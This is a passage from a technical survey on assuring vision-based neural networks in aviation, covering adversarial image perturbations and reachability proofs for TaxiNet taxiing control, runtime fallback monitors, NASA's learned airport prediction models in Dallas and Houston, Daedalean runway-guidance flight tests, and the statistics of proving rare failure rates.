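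The researchers then searched for small changes to the images that would push the aircraft 10 metres off the line. For each image, a verification tool found the change that moved the steering furthest without altering any pixel by more than a limit δ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A second program learned by trial and error which way to push the aircraft at each moment, and scored higher if it caused a failure with small changes.

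The search found no failure with δ at 0.027. At 0.028 it found a failure that took 26 images, and at 0.04 one that took 11. Random changes were far less effective. With δ at 0.035, the researchers tried 5,000 of them at each step and kept the worst, but the aircraft never went more than 5 metres off the line.

At 0.04, pushing steadily to the left was enough, much like the constant error above. At 0.035 it was not, and the search instead turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. With more sizes of change available, the search swung the aircraft back and forth across the line until it ran off the edge. The simplified model above would damp such swings, but in the simulator the network's errors also depended on the aircraft's position, and the network was easiest to mislead while the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the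 disturbances from other starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge.

A developer could use that finding, for example by training on more images taken between dashes. The search does not give a failure rate, though, because the researchers chose the formula for how likely each disturbance was. Real puddles and skid marks are not optimised to mislead the network, but they can last for several images and change pixels by much more than 0.04.

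Later studies confirm that disturbed images are a problem for the whole control loop. In the taxiing simulation of *GUARDIAN* (2026), a calculated disturbance of size 0.021 drove an aircraft without a safety filter outside its limits. *SAVER* (2024) used random pixel noise and the steering rule above, with the aircraft starting 5 metres off the centreline and with a heading error of 10°. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within 1 metre of the line even 90% of the time. With perfect estimates, the aircraft in the simplified model gets to within a few centimetres of the line.

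### Proving safety for generated images

Simulated runs cover only some of the possible starting points and images. Katz and colleagues tried to cover all of them for the network used in the stress tests. No one can list every set of pixels that looks like a runway, so they trained a second network to generate runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that account for other differences, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Joining this generator to the steering network gives a single network that takes those four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels.

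They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the lowest and highest steering angles that any generated image could produce, and they used the motion equations to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step gives every place the aircraft could go, and possibly some it could not. A cell the calculation clears is therefore safe, but a cell it does not clear may still be safe.

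The aircraft stayed on the runway from any starting position with a reasonably small heading error. From headings within 10° of straight, it reached a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remained there. The unresolved cells were mainly those where the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards, probably with no room to turn. Because the calculation allows for the worst generated image at every step, it covers constant errors as well as alternating ones.

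In the stress tests, the aircraft had left the runway while using the same network, although with a different steering formula. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only images the generator can produce, because the generator was not trained to produce the disturbed ones. All its training images came from 200 metres of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also excluded extreme values of the two extra inputs, where the generated images often had visible flaws. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists other simplifications, including the use of tiny grey images and a smaller copy of the original generator. In low sun or on another runway, the proof would still be mathematically correct, but it might not cover the camera's images.

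Akinwande and colleagues address part of this problem with an image model that uses physical quantities such as lighting, which would let a developer state the range of conditions a proof covers. The two extra inputs in the earlier generator have no physical meaning, so a range of their values does not correspond to any such range. On taxiing images kept out of training, the new model's pixel error was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the earlier generator, which is almost the same size. They applied their new proof method to a car's emergency braking because earlier work had already verified the taxiing benchmark. All the images were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the image model to a real camera.

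### From image errors to the probability of leaving the taxiway

A worst-case proof shows whether the aircraft could leave the runway, but not how likely that is. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, estimated this probability for Boeing's larger network. They sorted 11,108 images from Boeing into five positions and three headings, and counted how often the network's estimate fell in each group. They then replaced the camera and network with these frequencies and used a program to calculate the probability of an error after a given number of steps.

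The network's average heading error was 7.86°. A constant error of that size in one direction would make the steering rule above hold the aircraft 4.7 metres off the line, while an error that alternated between left and right would have little effect. Some of the error was one-sided. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified it correctly 67.5% of the time, as pointing left 30.4% of the time and as pointing right 2.1% of the time.

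One can calculate the first two steps by hand from the published frequencies. An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight has a 39% chance of turning unnecessarily on the first step, and right turns are more than twice as common as left ones. The chance that it turns too far within two steps is 1.0%. The model is so coarse that any two successive turns in the same direction count as too far. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of images, and the chance of turning too far within two steps falls to 0.4% when calculated from the frequencies for those images.

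These probabilities assume that each image's error is independent of the last one, apart from the effect of the aircraft's position and heading. When the aircraft is in the leftmost position, the network places it on the centreline in 38% of images. If the errors are independent, this happens three times in a row about 6% of the time. If glare affects all three images in the same way, it could happen up to 38% of the time.

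The guard depends even more on this assumption. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, up to ten times, and in the model the aircraft does not move between pictures. Ten independent rejections have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, which is why the model almost never predicts an abort. But a puddle that causes one rejection will usually still be there in the next picture.

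Păsăreanu and colleagues say that their analysis assumes no distribution shift. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes that assumption by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets, with separate frequencies for each. It analyses 20 steps in either condition and can represent a change from one to the other. Separating the sets prevents good results in bright light from hiding a consistent error in the dark, but every new condition needs its own labelled images.

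### Assurance measures at new times of day

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines an *assurance measure*, Pr(|p| < 2 m), which is the probability that the aircraft's true position is within 2 metres of the centreline. While the aircraft taxis, a statistical model calculates this probability from the current image, TaxiNet's recent estimates and a flag for abnormal images, and forecasts it about two seconds ahead. If the probability of being 2 metres or more off the line reaches 30%, the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds. The system used the measure to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

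The tests used simulated conditions that had not been used to develop either TaxiNet or the assurance model. Under an overcast sky at 12:15, one version of TaxiNet detected only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line. It placed the aircraft close to the line almost regardless of its true position, so the steering would have done little to bring it back. The assurance model detected 99% of these cases, but also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within 2 metres. In clear weather at 11:45, TaxiNet detected 20% and the assurance model 80%. A version of TaxiNet trained differently detected between 85% and 95% in three morning conditions, so the choice of training conditions had a large effect.

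The assurance model is a useful check on TaxiNet, but it was also trained to estimate position from simulated images, about 37,000 of them, and could fail in the same conditions. Its threshold may also be too high for unfamiliar conditions. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model to spread its probability evenly over nine position ranges when the inputs are unlike its training data. Seven of those ranges are within 2 metres of the centreline, so an even spread gives a 2/9 probability, or 22%, that the aircraft is outside. That is below the 30% threshold, so the model would let the aircraft continue even when it could not estimate the aircraft's position.

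### Whether the fallback can still act

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole system, for example by asking how many bad images in a row would cause a failure. An unfamiliar image is dangerous to a taxiing aircraft if it can lead to an unsafe state that the fallback cannot prevent in time.

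Suppose the aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline and its fallback is to brake in a straight line. It is moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10° outwards, the monitor takes one second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 5 metres before braking and 6.25 metres while braking, which takes it 2 metres sideways. To stop within the 6 metres, it must therefore be less than 4 metres from the centreline when the problem starts. If rain halves the braking, that distance falls to 3 metres, and the rain also makes the camera less reliable.

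In the usual design for such a switch, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a monitor watches for an imminent violation and hands control to a verified backup controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends basing the switch on reachability, which means calculating during operation where the vehicle could go next. But that calculation needs the aircraft's current position, and if the camera is the only source of that position, a camera failure removes the information needed to decide when to switch.

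Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, avoid this by planning the fallback before the camera fails. At every step, their controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan that uses only measurements that remain reliable, such as speed. The fallback has to end in a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the camera. For the taxiing aircraft, this means being stopped on the runway. Let R_k be all the states the aircraft could be in after k steps of the fallback, given normal estimation errors, X the permitted states and X_R the recovery set. The controller requires

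R_k ⊆ X for k = 0 … T, and R_{T+1} ⊆ X_R.

Both plans must begin with the same command. If the camera fails just after the aircraft carries out that command, the rest of the fallback is still available.

This condition changes how the vehicle behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road and could land safely only on the ground to either side of it. With a controller that searched for a landing place only after the drone's vision failed, the drone came down on the road. With the new controller, it slowed before the road and crossed only once the controller had a plan that would reach the far side.

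For the taxiing test, the researchers trained a network on 40,000 simulated images from clear mornings. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. The researchers then set the monitor's threshold using 100 runs that began clear and could turn to rain, snow or darkness, and tested the full system on 900 more. With a permitted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that the fallback stopped would otherwise have run off. The monitors tested on ordinary LARD images were much less selective, although heavy weather is probably easier to detect than an error on a clear image.

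The method also gives a guarantee. If n of the calibration runs included a camera fault, then

P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where δ is the risk setting of the monitor. D is the difference between calibration and service in how the first undetected faults are distributed, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 faults, the third term is about 1%. The network's training images do not appear in the formula, so the guarantee can hold in weather the network has never met, as long as that weather was in the calibration runs. If the aircraft then moves to an airport with different lighting or markings, D is no longer zero, and Sinha and colleagues note that it cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions.

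A fallback that the aircraft can reach can still create a new danger. In the taxiing simulation, a stopped aircraft counts as safe because it cannot run off the side, but on an active runway it may be in the path of a landing aircraft. The controller also cannot resume normal taxiing after a false alarm. To use the controller at a working airport, a developer would need a recovery set that accounts for other traffic, such as positions clear of the runway, and the aircraft would have to be able to reach one of them without its camera.

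## Live airport predictions and flight trials: whether test accuracy holds in operation

Almost all the results so far come from recorded data or simulators. Checking whether a test score holds up in operation requires applying the same measure to the same model on held-out data and in live use. NASA's airport prediction services and a runway-guidance system that the FAA helped to test in flight each provide part of that comparison.

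*Offline replay* runs a model on recorded data. NASA's *Digital Information Platform Technical Papers*, in its summary of a 2025 trial, defines *shadow mode* as running a system that makes predictions in real time while nobody acts on its recommendations. In operational use, people do act on them. Shadow mode can reveal late or missing data that would not appear in a replay of tidy records, but only operational use shows how the predictions change what people do.

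### Runway and time predictions in Dallas

NASA's system is designed to cut departure delays. When traffic or weather restricts a departure route, a scheduler estimates when each flight would take off on its filed route and on alternatives the airline listed in advance. If an alternative would save enough time, the system proposes it to the airline, which can request it from air traffic control.

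The scheduler needs predictions of which runway each flight will use, how long an unobstructed taxi would take and when arriving aircraft will land. For the older version, engineers drew a network of gates, taxiways and runways for each airport and wrote controllers' local habits into decision trees. This worked well in Dallas but took so much effort that it delayed expansion to other airports. *Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, by Coupe, Amblard and colleagues, describes a replacement that learns to make the same predictions from records of past flights.

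NASA ran the two versions side by side from 29 April to 16 September 2022 at Dallas/Fort Worth and the smaller Dallas Love Field, which together had about 337,000 arrivals and departures in that time. The developers measured the results themselves.

| Prediction | Moment of prediction | Measure | Older system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure runway, Dallas/Fort Worth | Pushback from the gate | Correct | 94.2% | 93.2% |
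| Arrival runway, Dallas/Fort Worth | Crossing the arrival fix | Correct | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Landing time, Dallas/Fort Worth | Crossing the arrival fix | Within 2 minutes | 66.1% | 78.9% |
| Take-off time, Dallas/Fort Worth | Pushback from the gate | Within 5 minutes | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Take-off time, Love Field | Pushback from the gate | Within 5 minutes | 57.9% | 73.8% |

(The arrival fix is a named point where flights enter the airspace around the airport. The take-off figures cover only American Airlines at Dallas/Fort Worth and Southwest at Love Field.)

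The learned system matched or beat the older one on nearly every measure, though it still predicted the wrong arrival runway for more than a third of flights. The two largest gains came mainly from removing a constant bias. Aircraft landed on average 1.29 minutes later than the older system predicted and 0.29 minutes later than the learned one predicted, but the spread of the errors was similar, at 1.87 minutes for the older system and 1.74 for the learned one. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, adding one minute to each of the older system's predicted landing times would have produced about three quarters of the gain.

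Scoring take-off times at pushback also leaves out the period when the older system should do best. Once an aircraft is moving, the older system updates the aircraft's path every 30 seconds from surveillance data. The learned system updates only once, when the aircraft leaves the ramp for the taxiways.

There is no live accuracy figure for taxi time. The model predicts how long an aircraft would take to taxi with no other traffic in the way, but most aircraft meet other traffic, so there is seldom a true value to compare with. Coupe and colleagues could report only that the learned predictions were on average 1.48 minutes longer than the older ones, and they don't know which are more accurate.

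### Why live inputs are worse than recorded ones

All of these comparisons are between two live systems, so they do not show how much accuracy the learned models lost between offline testing and live operation. NASA's engineers track this with a monitoring display for the departure-runway model, which shows the model's accuracy in offline validation next to its accuracy over the past few hours and sorts the live predictions by the quality of their inputs.

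In one snapshot of 96 predictions, the model was right on 87.9% of the 66 whose inputs were all correct and 81.5% of the 27 with at least one wrong input. The departure fix, the point where a flight leaves the terminal airspace, is a typical wrong input because the plan may change after the model has run. The difference in accuracy is too small to rely on with so few flights, since two more correct predictions among the 27 would have closed it. If it is real, a replay with perfect inputs would show about 88% accuracy, compared with 86% in live use.

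This mistake is easy to make with a historical archive, because the archive records the fix each flight actually used. Errors can also pass from one model to another. The runway model takes the predicted airport configuration as an input, and the taxi and landing-time models take the predicted runway. A test that gives each model the true values of its inputs would miss these errors.

Differences in software can cause a distribution shift even if nothing at the airport has changed. For example, if the training program fills in a missing wind reading with the last known value but the live program fills it in with zero, the model receives inputs unlike those in its training data. To prevent this, NASA's engineers store each model and its final input-processing steps as a single file and use that file in both programs.

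The live departure-runway service also has a simple runtime monitor. If a core input is missing, the service returns a default answer, and if the model predicts a southbound runway while the airport's broadcast reports northbound operations, the service replaces the prediction. These rules applied to only three of the 96 predictions in the snapshot. The published live accuracy therefore measures the service with its corrections, and a fair comparison would use an offline score that includes them too.

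### Drift, runway closures and the 2020 collapse in traffic

*Drift* is a gradual loss of accuracy after deployment as conditions move away from the training data. NASA recalculates accuracy every night to check for it. Throughout the 2022 evaluation, the learned system predicted landing times more accurately than the system it was compared with. For departure runways, the two systems' 14-day average accuracy rose and fell together.

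The older system is a useful baseline here, much like the simple forecaster in the ControlledShifts experiments. When both systems lose accuracy in the same week, the likely cause is something that made prediction harder for both, such as storms. A drop in only the learned system's accuracy would suggest drift. However, this comparison can't distinguish bad weather from a fault in a data feed that both systems use.

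The models showed no visible drift over four and a half months, which is encouraging, but they may have been retrained during that time. In slides on the evaluation, Coupe describes upkeep of the learned models as semi-automated, whereas the older system needed continuous maintenance. Coupe and colleagues give no retraining schedule. The steady results could therefore come either from models that stay accurate without retraining or from models that engineers kept updating, so an airport that planned to run the system without upkeep could not rely on them. The evaluation also ran only from spring to early autumn, so it included no winter operations.

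Construction left Love Field with only one runway in use for most of the evaluation. This made runway prediction trivial there, so Coupe and colleagues excluded the airport from their runway results. Including it would have raised the average accuracy even though the airport was operating abnormally. The days just after the runway closed and just after it reopened would be more informative, because a model trained on the previous arrangement is most likely to be wrong then.

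Take-off predictions at Love Field cover the construction period, and the learned system's advantage was largest at that airport. The older system's predictions were 3.6 minutes too late on average, and the learned system's were about 2 minutes too late. One possible reason is that the older system's hand-built rules suited an airport with two runways. But errors are not reported separately for before, during and after the closure, so the difference could equally be a lasting feature of Love Field.

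The collapse in air traffic in spring 2020 would have been a much harsher test, but the side-by-side evaluation began two years later, so it cannot compare prediction errors before, during and after the collapse. The system's design gives some indication of which predictions would have suffered. Unobstructed taxi time excludes queues by definition, so empty taxiways should not have changed it much. The scheduler calculates queues from the flights present, so it would have adjusted as traffic fell. The departure-runway model seems more vulnerable to error because it has learned how controllers divide flights among busy runways, which they have less need to do when there are few flights.

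A fall in traffic could also hide a decline in a model's performance. Take-off times are easier to predict when queues are short, so the average error may drop even if the model is doing worse than a simple rule. As at Love Field, a developer would need to run a baseline over the same weeks to notice the decline.

### From Dallas to Houston

NASA next ran the system in shadow mode in the Houston area, with the stated aim of checking that its real-time behaviour matched the results from offline training. The Dallas figures lack this comparison. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability*, a summary of four years of live use in both areas, reports departure-runway accuracy above 90% in Houston in the 2025 fiscal year. It also reports that the system predicted departure times more accurately than the FAA's existing traffic-flow system at every airport evaluated.

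The summary gives no offline accuracy to compare with the 90%. The models kept nearly all their accuracy in service if the offline figure was 91%, but the share of wrong runway predictions may have risen fivefold if it was 98%. Until both numbers are public, nobody can use the Houston result to decide how much to discount a held-out score elsewhere.

The success in Houston is evidence that NASA's method transfers between airports when local data are available, because engineers run nearly the same training code on each airport's own records. It does not show whether a model can work at an airport missing from its training data, which the Amelia experiments tested.

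### When predictions change the outcome

In operational use, people act on predictions, which can change the outcomes used to check them. Suppose the system forecasts a 40-minute delay on a flight's filed route, and the airline moves the flight to another route. Nobody can then observe how long the delay on the first route would have been. The move also shortens the queue for the flights behind, so they take off earlier than forecast, and a forecast that was correct when the system made it is counted as an error.

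Feedback can also make a system look better than it is. Controllers gave the older system a plan for assigning flights to runways and then largely followed that plan, so its 94.2% for departure runways was not really a prediction score. If controllers also came to follow the learned system's runway predictions, its accuracy would rise without any improvement in the model. Retraining on those flights would then teach the next version to repeat the last one's choices.

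Another problem is that the system proposes a new route only when the predicted saving is large, and a prediction may be large only because it is too optimistic. Suppose every alternative route would really save 5 minutes, and the predictions average 5 minutes with a standard deviation of 6. If the system proposes every route with a predicted saving above 10 minutes, it picks a fifth of the flights. Their average predicted saving is 13.4 minutes but their real saving is still 5, even though the predictions are unbiased over all flights.

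Airlines then make a further selection from the proposed reroutes. In the 2025 fiscal year, the system identified 3,870 possible reroutes in Houston, and NASA reports an airline approval rate of 62%. Judging the forecasts only on flights that stayed on their filed routes would not remove the effect of selection, because airlines or controllers had some reason to leave those flights alone. Youlton, Amblard and Coupe, in *Quality of Candidate Flights and Submission Prediction in Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute*, explored models that predict which proposals an airline will submit. A good model could help correct for it by giving more weight to the unchanged flights that most resemble the rerouted ones.

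NASA estimates that each rerouted flight saved the area's airports close to an hour of delay in total. That figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the reroute. The most convincing check would be to withhold a small share of the proposed reroutes at random and compare the two groups of flights. This is easy to justify when the only harm is a few minutes of delay, but withholding collision warnings would be hard to justify, so their developers would have to collect this evidence in shadow mode, before anyone relies on the warnings.

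### Runway guidance in flight over Florida

The camera systems described earlier have also flown. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a joint project between the FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean. As in the LARD work, one network finds the runway and a second works on a small crop around it. The second network estimates six quantities that describe the runway's shape, rather than locating its four corners, and the system also needs the runway's width from a database.

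In March 2021 the team tested it on a Cessna 182 in two flights, with 18 test approaches and two final landings. A pilot flew the aircraft, and the system's output went to displays, so unlike the TaxiNet simulations, these were not closed-loop tests.

| Runway | Approaches in training data | Conditions | Flown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Clear day | 4 | Good guidance; brief losses in the two with sharp turns |
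| Vero Beach 12L | None | Clear day | 4 | Good guidance in two; no guidance in two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | Low sun and glare | 3 | Good guidance in all three |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Dusk to after sunset | 7 | Guidance began later as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Day; low light | 2 | Worked by day; did not engage in low light |

In the offline results, the second network's errors on new images of familiar runways were close to those on its training images, but its errors on an unseen runway were more scattered and off-centre. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of the training runways. They had no separate test set, so these results come from validation data also used to choose between models.

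The system did fail on an unseen runway in flight, but for a different reason. Vero Beach has two parallel runways, and on two approaches to 12L the other one came into view first. The system detected several runways and could not identify the right one. Its estimates became very uncertain, and it gave no guidance, which is much safer than guiding the aircraft to the wrong runway. Measuring error on image crops that each show a single runway could not have revealed this problem, however many unseen runways the developers had used.

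Another fault was in the runway database rather than the networks. The database had the wrong width for 12R, so on the first approach the system slightly underestimated both distance and height. A camera alone cannot tell a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further off. If the recorded width is 5% too small, the aircraft appears 5% closer and 5% lower, so the descent angle still looks right.

The system performed worse as the light faded on the evening approaches. It was meant to give guidance from about 2 nautical miles out to 0.3. On its first midday approach, it engaged at 1.9 miles. On the evening approaches to Sebastian 23, it engaged first at 1.4 miles and then steadily closer in, though always more than a mile out, so at worst it covered a little over 40% of the intended distance. FAA pilots noted that in the evening they could see the runway when the system could not detect it.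 The camera had a fixed aperture and a short exposure limit, so a better camera might help more than retraining.

The offline and in-flight errors are not directly comparable, because the offline analysis measured angles and distances within the image, while the flight analysis compared the calculated path with GPS. On the first approach, the calculated path agreed with GPS to within 0.3° most of the way. But the team assumed that GPS could be off by 10 metres, and at the near end of the evaluated stretch, a 10-metre height error would change the reported angle by almost 0.4°. The team corrected the GPS altitude at touchdown, which would remove a constant offset but not one that varied during the approach.

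The aircraft also carried an unfinished version of the system. Its computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds, which explains the brief losses during sharp turns. The check for out-of-distribution images was switched off because it was not ready. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway, and the flights did not test whether the finished check would have rejected it. The seven approaches to unseen runways all took place at one airport on one day, so they are weak evidence of how often the system would fail at other airports.

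More recent flights have given the system more control over steering. The trade publication AIN (2025) describes tests in which Daedalean and the equipment maker Moog connected Daedalean's camera system to the flight management system of a Bell OH-58 helicopter. The camera system worked out its position from features on the ground, without GPS, and the helicopter could use that position to navigate autonomously. Because the position estimate guides the flight, a steady error would pull the aircraft off its route, as in the taxiing example. Checking whether this happens would require the position error in these flights and the error of the same software on recorded images of the same terrain.

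## A numerical failure rate: what test data can prove when conditions change

The Florida flights included 18 test approaches, far too few to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a developer claims that a runway detector fails dangerously, by giving a misleading position without warning, on at most one approach in 100,000. To support the claim, the developer flies n test approaches and sees no dangerous failure. If each approach has the same probability of failure p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean test is

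(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

When the failure rate p times the number of trials n is 3, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. A test with no failures therefore makes any failure rate above 3/n implausible, which statisticians express as 95% confidence that p ≤ 3/n. Supporting a rate of at most one failure in 100,000 at that confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Eighteen approaches without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 15%.

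The cargo airline for which Durand and colleagues developed their detector operated a little over 400 flights a week, so its fleet would need about 14 years to fly 300,000 approaches. For catastrophic failures, which may occur at most once in a billion flight hours, the same calculation gives three billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, so the test would require as many flight hours as 30 such fleets accumulate in their entire service.

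The 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% chance of being safe. A detector can also meet the claim and still be likely to fail the test. One that fails exactly once in 100,000 approaches meets the claim, but it would get through 300,000 approaches without a failure only 5% of the time. To pass 19 times out of 20, a detector would need a failure rate of about one in six million. If the developer decides in advance to tolerate a single failure, the test needs 474,000 approaches.

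### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera records thousands of frames in a few landings, so the number of images overstates the number of independent trials. Durand and colleagues' test set has 3,488 real images from nine flights. If the detector were right on every image and the images were independent, its error rate would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence. If each flight counts as one trial, the failure rate could be as high as 28% per flight at the same confidence level, even with no errors on any of the nine.

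The second figure is the relevant one, because glare that hides the runway in one frame of an approach probably hides it in the next. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With m at about 388, even a ρ of 0.1 makes the 3,488 images equivalent to 88 independent ones for estimating an average error.

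Whole approaches can be correlated too, for example when they all use the same runway in the same week. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied what happens when an assessor has some doubt that test results are independent. In some cases, a very long run without failures eventually lowers justified confidence in the system. This is because an unsafe system can also run for a long time without failing if its failures come in clusters. The longer the run, the more plausible this explanation may become compared with independent successes.

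### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is an average of ten billion hours to failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would be expected after 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. They then examined ways to avoid such a test.

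One approach is to repair each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen with each repair. The trend implied that the program needed 23 repairs to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less reliable for a learned detector, because retraining can correct its errors on one runway and cause new ones on another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows only tests of the same software version to support a reliability claim, so a developer who retrains after a failure can no longer count the earlier tests.

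Redundancy does not shorten the test, because showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe. Suppose three versions of a program vote, and each fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. At one execution per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, and each version needs only a feasible amount of testing. Without independence, the system's failure probability over an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Two runway detectors trained on similar images would probably also fail together in haze, and so might a detector and its monitor.

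Simulation makes it practical to test 300,000 approaches. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has relaxed the old limits on test length, but point out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the method used to judge whether answers are correct. For a runway detector, the image generator is also in doubt. Completing 300,000 rendered approaches without a failure bounds the failure rate only for rendered approaches, and a difference between rendered and real glare could matter more than the statistical margin.

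Littlewood and Strigini also point out that their earlier work set no fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on how reliable software can be shown to be, although it is often read as setting one. How much one can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. A large operator may therefore be able to show a rate of one failure in 100,000 approaches, but not one failure in a billion hours.

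### Adding evidence from before the test

Nobody flies a detector for the first time knowing nothing about it. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible failure rate and update these as test results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who begins with no useful knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give a further t hours without one a probability of

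t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. Strong reliability claims therefore require strong beliefs before testing, and the danger is that an assessor may choose a convenient prior distribution that already assumes the conclusion.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a reply to this problem. In the version developed by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no real system could go. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the claim least support. After n clean trials, that distribution puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p. Confidence in the claim is then

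θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, the ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. For the runway detector, whose goal is one failure in ten million approaches, the same formula requires about 75,000 approaches if the assessor has 90% prior confidence that it meets that goal, and 520,000 with 10%.

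Most of the argument is therefore about where the 90% comes from. It could come from the developer's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if n earlier products all succeeded and nothing else is known about the chance of success, the next will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier detectors, each known to have failed less than once in ten million approaches, and no developer has such a record. Zhao and colleagues would base the confidence mainly on simple safety subsystems with no learned parts, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The geometric check on runway corners could be one of these subsystems, but verifying its code would not show that it catches the detector's errors.

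The method also requires far more test mileage after a failure. For a claim of about four deaths per billion miles, and with 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a fatality. After one fatality, the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles. It rises this much because the assessor's stated belief allows that a good car may almost never have a fatal accident, which would make a single one strong evidence that this car is bad.

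Poor records can hide that effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares assessors who know only that a safety monitor failed with assessors who also know whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. With one set of prior beliefs, the better-informed assessor's confidence drops to zero after a single failure and never recovers, because those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor never fails in that way. The assessor with the vaguer record can regain confidence after further operation without failures. A calculation meant to be cautious therefore gives a more optimistic result because the log omits the type of failure. This is another reason for a runway detector's log to separate missed runways from misplaced ones.

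Zhao and colleagues also consider a move to new conditions. In their example, a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the claim there, and its maker wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no more testing. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million clean miles in the second city, and with 80% confidence, 170 million, far more than the first city required. A developer bringing a detector to a new airport would rarely have grounds for 99% confidence, given how badly the forecasting model trained on seven airports did in New Orleans.

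### One approach in a thousand of an untested kind

Imagine that the detector has passed its test and really does fail once in 100,000 approaches of the kinds tested. In service, one approach in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the test, such as a snow-covered runway, and the detector fails dangerously on 10% of those. Let w be the share of untested approaches, r₀ the failure rate on tested kinds and r₁ the rate on the untested kind. The total is

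(1 − w)r₀ + w·r₁ = 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00011,

or 11 failures in 100,000 approaches. Ten of the eleven come from the snowy runways. No amount of further testing on clear ones would reduce them, and even a detector that was perfect on every tested kind would exceed the claim tenfold.

A monitor that catches a share c of the dangerous failures on snow changes the second term to w·r₁·(1 − c). If c is 90%, the total falls to about 2 in 100,000. This is a large improvement but still twice the claimed rate, because failures on the tested kinds alone already reach that rate. The three monitors on the LARD detector together caught only about half of its errors on ordinary images. If they caught the same share of dangerous failures on snow, the total would be 6 in 100,000.

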